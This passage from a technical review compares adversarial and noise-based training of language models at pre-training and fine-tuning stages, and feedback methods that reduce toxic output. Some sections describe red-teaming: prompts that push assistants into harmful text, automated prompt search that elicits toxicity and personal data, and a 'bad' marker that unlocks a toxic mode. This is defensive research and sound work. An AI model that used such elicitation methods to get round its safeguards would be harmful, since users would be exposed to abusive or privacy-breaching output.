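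The random noise is necessary because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical. Their difference is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Repeating steps 2 and 3 can make the attack stronger, but Liu and colleagues did them only once, to save time. They also started with ordinary training and switched to ALUM later.

BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and often several words would fit, which is why Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with each other rather than with the label. Suppose the sentence is "She poured the ___ into a cup" and the original word was "tea". A model might give tea 40%, coffee 40% and milk 20%. If altering the embeddings shifts this to 30%, 50% and 20%, the difference between the predictions is about 0.05 (the KL divergence, added up in both directions), while the ordinary loss is 0.92. The smoothness term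 would hardly count with a weight of 1, but a weight of 10 raises it to about 0.5. It disappears once the two predictions agree, even if both give coffee 40%. A term based on the label would disappear only when the model gave tea 100%, so multiplying it by ten would push the model strongly towards a certainty that the sentence doesn't justify.

Liu and colleagues found that pre-training benefited from a large weight, α, on the adversarial term. They set α to 10 in pre-training and to 1 in fine-tuning, where an example usually has a single correct label and there is less reason to doubt it.

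### What adversarial pre-training gained

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues pre-trained three copies of BERT on Wikipedia. They trained one for a million ordinary steps, another for a million steps with ALUM in the second half, and the third for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long as the ALUM run. They then fine-tuned all three in the ordinary way.

SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The F1 score measures how well the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right answer. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, and Adversarial SQuAD inserts a distracting sentence into the passage. ANLI has sentence pairs like those in MNLI, but people wrote them to fool a model.

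| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, harder version (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, easier version (F1) | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| ANLI test set (accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

ALUM beat the time-matched model on every test, and the matching looks fair. For the two runs to take equally long, an ALUM step must take about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one, which is plausible given the extra passes through the network. ALUM also seems to improve robustness to adversarial examples in particular, beyond improving the model in general. The additional ordinary steps raised the score on SQuAD 1.1 by 1.1 points and on the harder adversarial version by 2.2. ALUM scored 1.2 and 4.2 points higher than that longer run.

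The time-matched model was at a disadvantage because it got no new text. Liu and colleagues used 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia, which a million training steps already cover many times. Most developers would spend the extra time on fresh data. RoBERTa's smaller version, trained on 160 gigabytes, scores 87.6% on MNLI, compared with 85.8% for ALUM. RoBERTa also used more compute, so this comparison doesn't settle which is the better use of compute, but more text is clearly a serious alternative to adversarial training.

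In the second experiment, on continual pre-training, Liu and colleagues trained the large RoBERTa for another 100,000 steps on part of its original corpus. With the ordinary objective, accuracy barely changed, going from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on film reviews. With ALUM, it reached 90.9% and 96.6%. On the harder version of Adversarial SQuAD, ALUM gained 3.2 points of F1 over the original RoBERTa. (The published table gives RoBERTa higher exact-match scores than F1 scores, which is impossible, so the two columns are evidently swapped.) Liu and colleagues did not report robustness results for ordinary continual pre-training, but a large gain is unlikely given how little it changed accuracy elsewhere.

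Liu and colleagues also report that ALUM gains 7.3 points on the ANLI test set, but more than half of that gain comes from a mismatched comparison. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that RoBERTa scores 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the subset by writers whose work is not in the training data. Liu and colleagues compared ALUM's 57.0% on the whole set with RoBERTa's 49.7% on the subset. When both models are scored on the whole set, ALUM's gain is 3.3 points.

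### The missing arm

In their third experiment, Liu and colleagues combined adversarial continual pre-training with adversarial fine-tuning. This added 1.1 points on ANLI's development set and between 0.4 and 0.7 points on several other tests. They charted the original RoBERTa, ALUM with ordinary fine-tuning, and ALUM with adversarial fine-tuning. They left out the original RoBERTa with adversarial fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell whether the pre-training stage contributed anything that adversarial fine-tuning would not have provided on its own.

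Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) fill the gap with an earlier paper, *SMART*. They fine-tuned the same large RoBERTa on the same four datasets, using the method that Liu and colleagues later combined with ALUM. That method has the same smoothness term as ALUM, plus a penalty on changing the model's predictions too much in one update.

| Adversarial training of RoBERTa | ANLI development set | ANLI test set |
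|---|---|---|
| At neither stage | not reported | 53.7% |
| In fine-tuning only (SMART) | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| In continual pre-training only (ALUM) | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| At both stages | 58.8% | not reported |

The two single-stage models perform about equally well. Each test set has 3,200 examples, so the sampling error is about 0.9 points, which is larger than any difference between the models. The small BERT's results on MNLI are also close. SMART raised its score from 84.5% to 85.6% by changing only fine-tuning, and ALUM raised it to 85.8% by changing half of pre-training. On at least seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a collection of standard language tests, the large RoBERTa scored higher with SMART than with ALUM followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The SMART and ALUM scores come from different papers with different tuning, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign that adversarial training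 works better in pre-training than in fine-tuning.

Adversarial pre-training takes more compute than adversarial fine-tuning. Continual pre-training with ALUM took a week on 32 GPUs, while adversarial fine-tuning roughly doubles the length of a short run. But ALUM's benefit on ANLI persisted after ordinary fine-tuning on more than a million labelled pairs, so a developer who releases a model for many others to fine-tune needs to run the adversarial pre-training only once.

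Not all of SMART's benefit comes from adversarial training, either. The SMART paper tested the method with each part removed in turn, fine-tuning BERT on RTE, a set of only 2,500 sentence pairs. The full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the version without the adversarial term still reached 70.8%, so on small datasets either part can prevent most of the overfitting. On the much larger MNLI, the adversarial term accounted for most of the gain.

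### Fixed test sets and live attacks

None of these robustness tests attacks the model being evaluated. In a live attack, a program searches for changes to the input that fool that model. To collect ANLI, the researchers instead showed people a passage and a label and asked them to write a sentence that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. They used a BERT model in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The dataset is difficult, but it was finished before ALUM existed.

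Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, ran four live attacks, all of which replace words, on BERT models that classify film reviews. They compared seven ways of fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning. These are some of the results on IMDB, a collection of long reviews:

| Fine-tuning method | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy without attack | Fine-tuning time |
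|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 93.5% | 79 minutes |
| With reworded copies of the reviews | 41.6% | 93.4% | 211 minutes |
| With word replacements found during training | 49.2% | 92.7% | 1,494 minutes |
| Embedding attack, using the label | 66.2% | 93.8% | 158 minutes |
| Embedding attack, using the model's own prediction | 71.4% | 93.2% | 163 minutes |

The method in the last row uses the same kind of smoothness term as ALUM and SMART, and it left the model easier to attack than ordinary fine-tuning did. On a second set of reviews, it did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Altinisik and colleagues blame noisy labels, because many reviews are neither wholly positive nor negative. But Liu and colleagues recommend this same term for noisy labels. Whatever the cause, a good score on ANLI is weak evidence that a model can withstand a live attack.

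The reworded copies, which did best on IMDB, came from translating each review into another language and back. Altinisik and colleagues call this "pre-training data augmentation", meaning that they made the copies once, before fine-tuning began. The method doesn't involve the pre-training stage. Searching for word replacements during training also worked fairly well, but took 19 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. At that rate, Olmo 3's 47 days of pre-training would become almost two and a half years.

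Live attacks sometimes produce sentences whose right answer has changed or become unclear, so *ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) went back to a fixed dataset, AdvGLUE, which contains examples from 14 kinds of attack that people had checked. Averaged over four tasks, SMART raised the small RoBERTa's accuracy from 25% to 35%, and FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, raised it to 37%. The large RoBERTa scored 55% with ordinary fine-tuning and 59% to 60% with either method. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore helped, but choosing the larger pre-trained model helped about three times as much.

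### Keeping what pre-training taught

Training on altered embeddings can protect a model against live attacks if the alterations resemble the attack. Dong and colleagues let each word's vector move anywhere in the region between its synonyms' vectors, rather than only a tiny distance from its starting point. Under one live attack on IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy was 38.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8% after adversarial fine-tuning. Across two datasets, two attacks and two models, adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy by 18 to 60 points.

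Dong and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning aggravates forgetting. It usually takes several times as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning, and the weights move further from their pre-trained values throughout. They also move further if the developer emphasizes robustness more. Some of what the model forgets would have been useful, since general knowledge of language makes it easier to recognize that swapping in a synonym doesn't change a sentence's meaning.

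Their remedy, called RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. The frozen copy receives the original review, and the model in training receives an attacked version. The model in training must classify the review and also produce features that let a small additional network identify the frozen copy's features for that review among its features for other reviews with the same label. This preserves information without forcing the weights to stay close to their old values. RIFT raised accuracy under attack by another 0.9 to 3.2 points. Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights was less reliable and sometimes did harm.

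Ordinary pre-training supplies features that help with robustness, but in these results nearly all the resistance to attack came from adversarial fine-tuning.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

In image recognition, adversarial training is known to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. With language models, they found that it improved performance on unaltered text. Their method, FreeLB, runs several rounds of PGD on the embeddings and averages the weight changes from each round, which makes fuller use of the same computation. Applied only in fine-tuning, it raised the overall GLUE score of the small BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the large RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. ALUM likewise improved both ordinary and adversarial scores.

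Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Earlier studies of the trade-off mostly used labelled data, and pre-training on unlabelled text may avoid the trade-off. Changes to embeddings may also stay closer to natural language than random changes to an input. Neither reason explains FreeLB's gains very well, since FreeLB uses labelled data. Liu and colleagues left the theory to future work.

These methods may preserve accuracy only because they don't provide much robustness. In the experiments of Altinisik and colleagues, the method with the best ordinary accuracy on IMDB was no better than plain BERT against attacks, and training on word replacements gave more protection but lowered accuracy. Dong and colleagues' adversarially fine-tuned BERT resisted attacks well but classified only 78.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, whereas BERT normally classifies over 93% correctly. The reworded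 reviews are an exception, as they reduced successful attacks on IMDB by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. But stronger forms of adversarial training seem to involve much the same trade-off in language models as in image models.

### Starting from a model that isn't robust

The best evidence that adversarial pre-training helps comes from images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial fine-tuning to six image models that had gone through ordinary pre-training, and it often failed completely. On a task with 100 types of aircraft, a ConvNeXt model reached 7.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attacks prevented the models from learning the task at first, and on the aircraft task, learning began only after more than 30 of the 50 passes through the data.

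Introducing the attacks gradually solved most of this. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned without attacks for the first quarter of the run, increased the strength of the attacks until three quarters of the way through, and then kept it constant. They also tried both schedules on models that had already undergone adversarial pre-training. All the figures below are for the aircraft task under live attacks.

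| ConvNeXt's pre-training | Attacks in fine-tuning | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full strength throughout | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary | Gradual | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial | Full strength throughout | 78.3% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial | Gradual | 80.2% | 49.7% |

With a gradual start, the model with ordinary pre-training caught up on unaltered pictures but remained 24 points behind under attack. In the same comparison, the gap was about 11 points for types of car and 6 for everyday objects. Here, unlike in the ANLI results, adversarial fine-tuning did not make up for ordinary pre-training.

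Adversarial pre-training isn't always necessary. Another ConvNeXt, trained on captioned images in the style of CLIP and also without adversarial pre-training, reached 74.1% under attack on the cars when given a gradual start. The best adversarially pre-trained model reached 68.4%. So a better ordinary pre-training run can sometimes help more than an adversarial one. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether language models behave in the same way, but ALUM's schedule at least follows the same order, with ordinary training first and attacks later.

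### Generative models

Almost all the language models in these experiments classify text or pick out an answer. For models that generate text, recent research focuses on prompts that get an assistant to produce harmful text. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two methods that attack the embeddings during training. One lowers the probability of harmful answers to attacked prompts, and the other, CAPO, adapts preference training. According to the survey, a model trained against one type of attack often remains vulnerable to others. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same methods and gives more weight to the examples on which the attack does the most damage.

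*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory on why attacking embeddings during training should protect against attacks in words. It derives an upper limit on a simplified model's error on adversarial inputs, and this limit falls as the alterations allowed in training grow. This fits the contrast between the tiny alterations that did little against live attacks and the larger ones that Dong and colleagues used, though a proof about a simplified model can't establish how large the alterations should be in a real one.

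Other recent work applies adversarial training to models that score text, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several methods and tests whether they also protect against attacks left out of training. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) does intervene in pre-training, but it splits words into tokens at random and does not search for the worst case.

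None of these papers reports adversarial training during the pre-training of a large generative model. Liu and colleagues mention one small precedent from 2019, which used an LSTM. The argument for ALUM's smoothness term should apply to generative models as well, because an unfinished sentence usually has several reasonable next words, just as a gap in a sentence has several reasonable ways to fill it. Training time is an obvious obstacle, since ALUM's schedule would add about four weeks to Olmo 3's pre-training.

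## Typing noise and unusual tokenisation

Most typing errors in prompts aren't attacks, but they still reduce accuracy. *LANTERN* (2026) tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that accuracy fell as the share of typing errors rose. Larger models were not always more robust. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, so scale alone hasn't solved the problem. Most of the improvement in robustness to typing errors comes from fine-tuning, although fine-tuning depends on what the model learned about spelling in pre-training.

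### One word, many token sequences

Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding. The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is large enough. It applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so a given text always produces the same tokens.

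The vocabulary allows other sequences too. Steger and colleagues give the example of a small vocabulary with the 26 letters and the longer tokens "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" could then be any of these:

- revolution
- re + v + ol + ution
- r + e + v + o + l + u + t + i + o + n

The word can be tokenised in nine ways. It can be a single token, or it can be split into "re", "ol" and "ution", each of which can stay whole or break into letters, giving the other eight. Training normally uses only the single token, called the canonical tokenisation. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, which doesn't show which letters the word contains. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, where "book" is token 3092 and "cook" is token 171691.

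A small typing error can change several tokens. If someone types "revolutoin", a tokeniser with a small vocabulary has no token for the misspelled word and splits it into eight (re, v, ol, u, t, o, i, n) instead of one. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect on five real tokenisers. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The paper also compared a model that takes single characters as input with three that use ordinary tokens, all given the same training. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random, the character model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, and the others kept 49% to 55%.

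### Splitting tokens at random

Stochastic tokenisation trains the model on several of the valid sequences instead of one. The method of Sims and colleagues, StochasTok, works as follows:

1. It tokenises the text in the usual way.
2. It picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same thing, if the vocabulary has such a pair.
3. It repeats step 2 a set number of times. At a rate of 0.5, it makes one attempt for every two tokens in the original sequence.

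The method changes neither the text nor the vocabulary, so developers can switch it on or off at any stage of training. This makes it unusually good for comparing stages.

StochasTok can't produce every token sequence, because it can only split a token into two others from the vocabulary. No two tokens in the small vocabulary join to make "revolution", so StochasTok would never split that word. Steger and colleagues therefore built alternatives, including Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all token sequences that are a given number of splits away from the usual one.

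Sims and colleagues wanted to improve models' spelling, and left robustness to typing errors for later work. They pre-trained a model with 50 million weights using random splits, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. It reached almost perfect accuracy, which a normally pre-trained model did not. Models did not need to be pre-trained from scratch with random splits, because one that had finished 30,000 ordinary steps could also learn the spelling questions almost perfectly after 2,000 steps of continual pre-training with them.

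### Pre-training, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

Steger and colleagues used the same small design to study robustness. They pre-trained models with and without random splits, fine-tuned them normally on the spelling questions, and then split the tokens of the test questions. The models pre-trained with splits were more accurate throughout but also got worse as the number of splits grew. Steger and colleagues call this gain in robustness "mild". Using random splits in fine-tuning as well made the models much more robust, with no loss of accuracy on normally tokenised questions.

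They also tested all four combinations of stages against an attack. The attack tries token sequences close to the current one, keeps whichever most favours a wrong answer, and repeats. The wording of the question never changes. These results are for CUTE, a second set of spelling tasks, with StochasTok at a rate of 0.5 wherever they used it:

| Random splits in | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy under attack |
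|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 62% | 7% |
| Pre-training only | 79% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning only | 68% | 31% |
| Both stages | 86% | 67% |

Fine-tuning alone added 24 points under attack, compared with 14 for pre-training alone, and took a tenth as many steps. Together they added 60, so the pre-training stage mattered more than the word "mild" suggests. The small model probably knew too little about spelling for fine-tuning alone to make it robust. Its higher accuracy on the usual tokens after stochastic pre-training fits this explanation.

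A larger model may not need that help. Steger and colleagues took Llama-1b, which Meta had pre-trained normally, and fine-tuned it on the spelling questions with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% correctly but lost 29.8 percentage points when the test questions had randomly chosen token sequences. Fine-tuning with StochasTok reduced the loss to 11.7 points at a rate of 0.1 and 0.5 points at a rate of 0.5. Under attack, accuracy fell to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K.

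The option that needs the least compute is to leave the weights unchanged and put solved examples with split tokens in the prompt. Steger and colleagues tried this with ten examples on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They split the test questions heavily, with three attempts per token.

| Task | Usual tokens throughout | Only the question split | Question and examples split |
|---|---|---|---|
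| Spelling questions | 83.8% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| School science (ARC-E) | 78.2% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 52.4% | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Continuing a text (HellaSwag) | 54.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 92.0% | 88.2% | 87.7% |

The examples recovered most of the loss on spelling and social situations, half of it on science, and little or nothing on the last two tasks. Fine-tuning helped more, but it also used far more data (10,000 questions, each in ten random versions).

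Random splits at a rate of 0.5 during pre-training raised the small model's perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Steger and colleagues point out that every token in pre-training is also a prediction target, so the model must learn to produce split words as well as read them. In fine-tuning, the developer can split the question and leave the answer intact. This gives fine-tuning an advantage, though a lower split rate in pre-training may avoid most of the harm, since Sims and colleagues, whose default rate was 0.1, found no drop in standard benchmark scores.

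Sims and colleagues saw similar gains on spelling questions in a model with 275 million weights. But Steger and colleagues tested the robustness from stochastic pre-training only in a model less than half the size of the smaller BERT, and mostly on spelling tasks, where seeing a word in pieces helps directly. There is little evidence on real typing errors. On TokSuite, a test of sensitivity to tokenisation, stochastic pre-training raised accuracy on questions with keyboard slips from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on questions with contractions from 59% to 41%. Those percentages correspond to 41 questions of each kind, so the gain on keyboard slips is five questions. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%.

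### Why base models write nonsense

Ordinary post-training can make a model robust to unusual tokenisation it has never seen. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three assistants on 20 benchmarks, using randomly chosen tokenisations of the text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When every word was broken into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Unusual tokenisation sometimes improves performance. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised the Llama model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

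Zheng and colleagues then tested two model families at successive stages of training, using instructions split into characters. The base models wrote gibberish, with at most 32% of their words among the 10,000 most common in English. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear", so it had evidently understood something of the request. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

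To find out which part of fine-tuning was responsible, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. The results were no worse when they computed the loss on the instruction as well as the response, as in pre-training, or when they replaced the special chat format with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. But when they removed all markers between instruction and response, the share of common words in the output fell from 79% to 7%. When they kept the markers but replaced the dialogues with single passages cut in two, the share was 18%. The model seems to need examples in which a reply is clearly separate from the text it replies to.

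Two more tests show why. In the first, the Llama-3.1-8B base model correctly repeated a word that had been broken into characters 90.8% of the time, and the assistant did so 92.0% of the time. In the second, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which one word had a real error and the other was correct but oddly tokenised. The base model scored 48.2% and the assistant 55.8%, close to guessing. So both models can read the words, but they treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes. A base model continues text in the style it was given, including the mistakes, whereas an assistant has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes.

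This account also explains why the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Steger and colleagues' experiment performed fairly well even though it was a base model. It only assigned probabilities to ready-made answers, so it could not imitate the apparent mistakes.

### Adding noise to the fine-tuning data

Real typing errors are harder to handle than unusual tokenisation, because they change the text itself. Tao and colleagues first tried to make trained models more robust by fine-tuning the last four layers on pairs of clean and noisy text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the models scored as more robust on the researchers' measure of noise response, but their task accuracy fell to nearly zero. At a tenth of that rate, they kept their accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. Models that were already fairly robust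 gained nothing.

Noise-augmented instruction tuning worked better in places. Here the researchers corrupted some of the inputs during instruction tuning and trained the model to give the answer to the clean version. They trained all the weights of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and used LoRA on one with 7 billion. The columns show accuracy with different shares of the characters replaced at random:

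| Model and task | Tuning data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | Clean | 67% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
| | Noisy | 68% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| 1.5B, film reviews | Clean | 90% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| | Noisy | 87% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| 7B, news topics | Clean | 76% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| | Noisy | 72% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| 7B, film reviews | Clean | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |
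| | Noisy | 91% | 88% | 77% | 74% |

With 30% of characters replaced, noisy tuning helped in all four comparisons, by 5 to 19 points. That much noise is far worse than ordinary typing, since it leaves only about one in six five-letter words intact. At 10% and 20%, noisy tuning helped in two comparisons and hurt in the other two. Tao and colleagues write that accuracy on clean text stayed within a point of the baseline, but in their own figures it fell by three points in one case and four in another.

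They conclude that robustness to noise has to come from training, not from a later repair. This doesn't support pre-training over fine-tuning, because their successful method is also fine-tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model had already been instruction-tuned. The results more likely suggest that training on noisy text works better when the text comes with a task to solve.

Adding noise to the instructions used for fine-tuning has had a smaller effect. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 72 billion weights on about 123,000 examples. To add noise, they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words. They tested the models on MMLU with all the instructions garbled in the same ways. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.5% as a base model, 71.4% after clean instruction tuning and 72.8% after fully noisy tuning. For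 the other three models, noisy tuning beat clean tuning by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

One of their results suggests a more useful role for noise, which is that it can stop fine-tuning from removing robustness the base model already has. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 54.9% on garbled instructions before any tuning. Tuning on clean examples lowered this to 50.6%, although accuracy on clean instructions hardly changed. When half the tuning examples were noisy, the model scored 54.8% on garbled instructions, so the noise preserved its robustness without adding to it.

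### Reading the text and answering it

These findings make sense if robustness to noise takes two skills, working out the intended words and then answering normally. A large model learns much of the first skill in ordinary pre-training, probably because web text is full of misspellings and variant forms. The Llama base model could recover nine words in ten from single characters without special training. Fine-tuning can then teach the second skill quickly because the model has already learned much of the first, which is harder. The 50-million-weight model lacked much of the first skill, which would explain why random splits in pre-training helped it so much once fine-tuning used them too.

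An unusual tokenisation preserves every letter, so a model can in principle recover completely, and Llama-1b nearly did. But a typing error destroys information, so neither pre-training nor fine-tuning can enable a model to recover a word that the remaining letters and the context don't determine.

None of these researchers fine-tuned a model for robustness and then fine-tuned it again on ordinary text. The closest evidence is the CUTE experiment, where models pre-trained with random splits scored 67% under attack if fine-tuning also used splits and 21% if it didn't. A company that fine-tunes someone else's robust model on its own clean documents might therefore lose much of the protection. It could also use random splits in its own fine-tuning, which would make the training sequences somewhat longer but wouldn't make the model more expensive to use afterwards.

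## Steering away from toxic text with feedback

Web text contains insults, people's phone numbers and untidy code, and a base model that learns to predict it learns to produce all three. Korbak and colleagues tested whether automatic feedback corrects this better when applied throughout pre-training or only towards the end. Feedback throughout pre-training worked better on every task, though it is less clear why.

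### Scoring the training text

Korbak and colleagues ran the experiment on three tasks, each with its own scoring program. For toxicity they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. For personal data they used a program that counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers per character, and for Python style one that counted breaches of PEP 8, the language's style guide. They trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks and on 1.5 million Python files for the third.

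The same programs then scored 4,096 samples from each finished model. This makes the scores easy to compare, but a model could also score well by learning to produce text that the programs misjudge.

One way to train on scored text is to filter out the documents with the worst average scores. Korbak and colleagues kept the best quarter of the documents and repeated them about four times, so the model trained on filtered text had as many training tokens as the others.

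Unlikelihood training keeps the ordinary penalty, −log p, for acceptable sentences, where p is the probability the model gives the next word, and uses −log(1 − p) for bad ones. If the model gives the next word of an insult a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Lowering the probability to 0.01 reduces the penalty to 0.01, so training pushes the word's probability down.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's ordinary loss by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β is a constant. For toxicity, R runs from 0 (harmless) to −1 (certainly toxic) and β was set to 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still counts 37% as much as a harmless one. The model still learns to imitate insults, only more slowly, which probably explains why this method reduced toxicity so little. A variant that subtracts the model's predicted score from R did about as badly.

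Conditional training, the method with "good" and "bad" markers, worked best overall. Take an invented post: "The bus was late again. The driver is a brainless pig." The classifier might give the first sentence a toxicity of 0.0004 and the second 0.95. The model then trains, with the ordinary loss, on this:

*good:* The bus was late again. *bad:* The driver is a brainless pig.

Each marker is a single new token. Suppose one in ten sentences that follow a complaint about a bus is an insult. An ordinary model learns to write an insult there 10% of the time. Korbak and colleagues explained in an online discussion that, in conditional training, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" marker. If every insult falls in the other 95%, the model learns to write an insult 10.5% of the time after "bad" (0.10 ÷ 0.95) and almost never after "good". For ordinary prose, the sampling program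 blocks both markers after the opening "good", so the model can't switch to "bad" partway through.

Marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. With one marker per document, a harmless remark about the bus would get the same label as an insult elsewhere in it.

The average toxicity of the samples was 0.0141 with the standard objective and 0.0011 with conditional training, which was about thirteen times lower and still falling when training ended. Conditional training reduced ability only slightly on prose. After fine-tuning on GLUE, the standard model averaged 72.1, the conditional one 71.4, the filtered one 71.0 and the unlikelihood one 68.8. Reward-weighted regression scored 58.2, not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pre-training. Ability was harder to preserve on code, where the conditional model solved fewer problems than the standard one. Only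 filtering closed that gap, and only when the models had a hundred attempts at each problem.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

To compare stages, Korbak and colleagues took the standard model after 50% or 90% of its training tokens and trained it with feedback on the rest. They kept the batches in the same order, so all the models compared were trained on the same text. They also reset the learning rate, as is usual in fine-tuning, and tuned the settings separately for each late-feedback run.

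On personal data, the model with feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the second half and 0.0023 for feedback in the last tenth. The paper describes early feedback as two to three times more effective than feedback in the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of 1.8. The gap was also wide for toxicity. It was small for Python style, though feedback throughout still did best.

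To find prompts that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, the researchers then showed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, four prompts that had worked well and asked it for more, adding 20 new prompts per round for ten rounds. On personal data, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-feedback model reached after one. Across the tasks, models trained with feedback throughout were always more robust than those that received it only in the last tenth of training, and usually more robust than those that received it only in the second half. The advantage was clear for toxicity and personal data but not for Python style.

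Even the best models remained open to attack, and their scores kept rising without levelling off. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data.

### Is it better never to learn?

Korbak and colleagues propose the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They say they have no strong evidence for it, but point out that language models tend to retain their training data even while learning something new.

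At least two other things could have produced the gap. The full run included more feedback, and scores improved steadily for as long as feedback continued. The markers could also be responsible, because a model trained on them only late has to learn two unfamiliar tokens. Korbak and colleagues saw both behaviour and ability worsen for about the first 100 million tokens, which is a third of the shortest run but only 6% of the longer one.

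The hypothesis also fits the winning method rather poorly, because the conditional model did learn to write toxic text and tends to do so after the "bad" marker. Someone in the online discussion suggested deleting that marker before release, which would make the toxic mode harder to reach. Filtering comes closer to keeping a model from ever learning toxic text, but the filtered model did worse on toxicity than the conditional one. This test is imperfect because a document with a good average score can still contain a few insults. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a similar result on a larger scale, where a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those compared under standard sampling.

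A better explanation is that the model benefits from seeing labeled toxic text because it can learn what such text looks like without adopting it as the default. Late feedback has to change a default the model has already learned, so part of the Fresh Start Hypothesis may still be correct. To test this, someone would have to hold the amount of feedback constant and introduce the markers early in every model.

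### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text without any labels. They pre-trained copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They mixed in text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained each version twice from different random starts.

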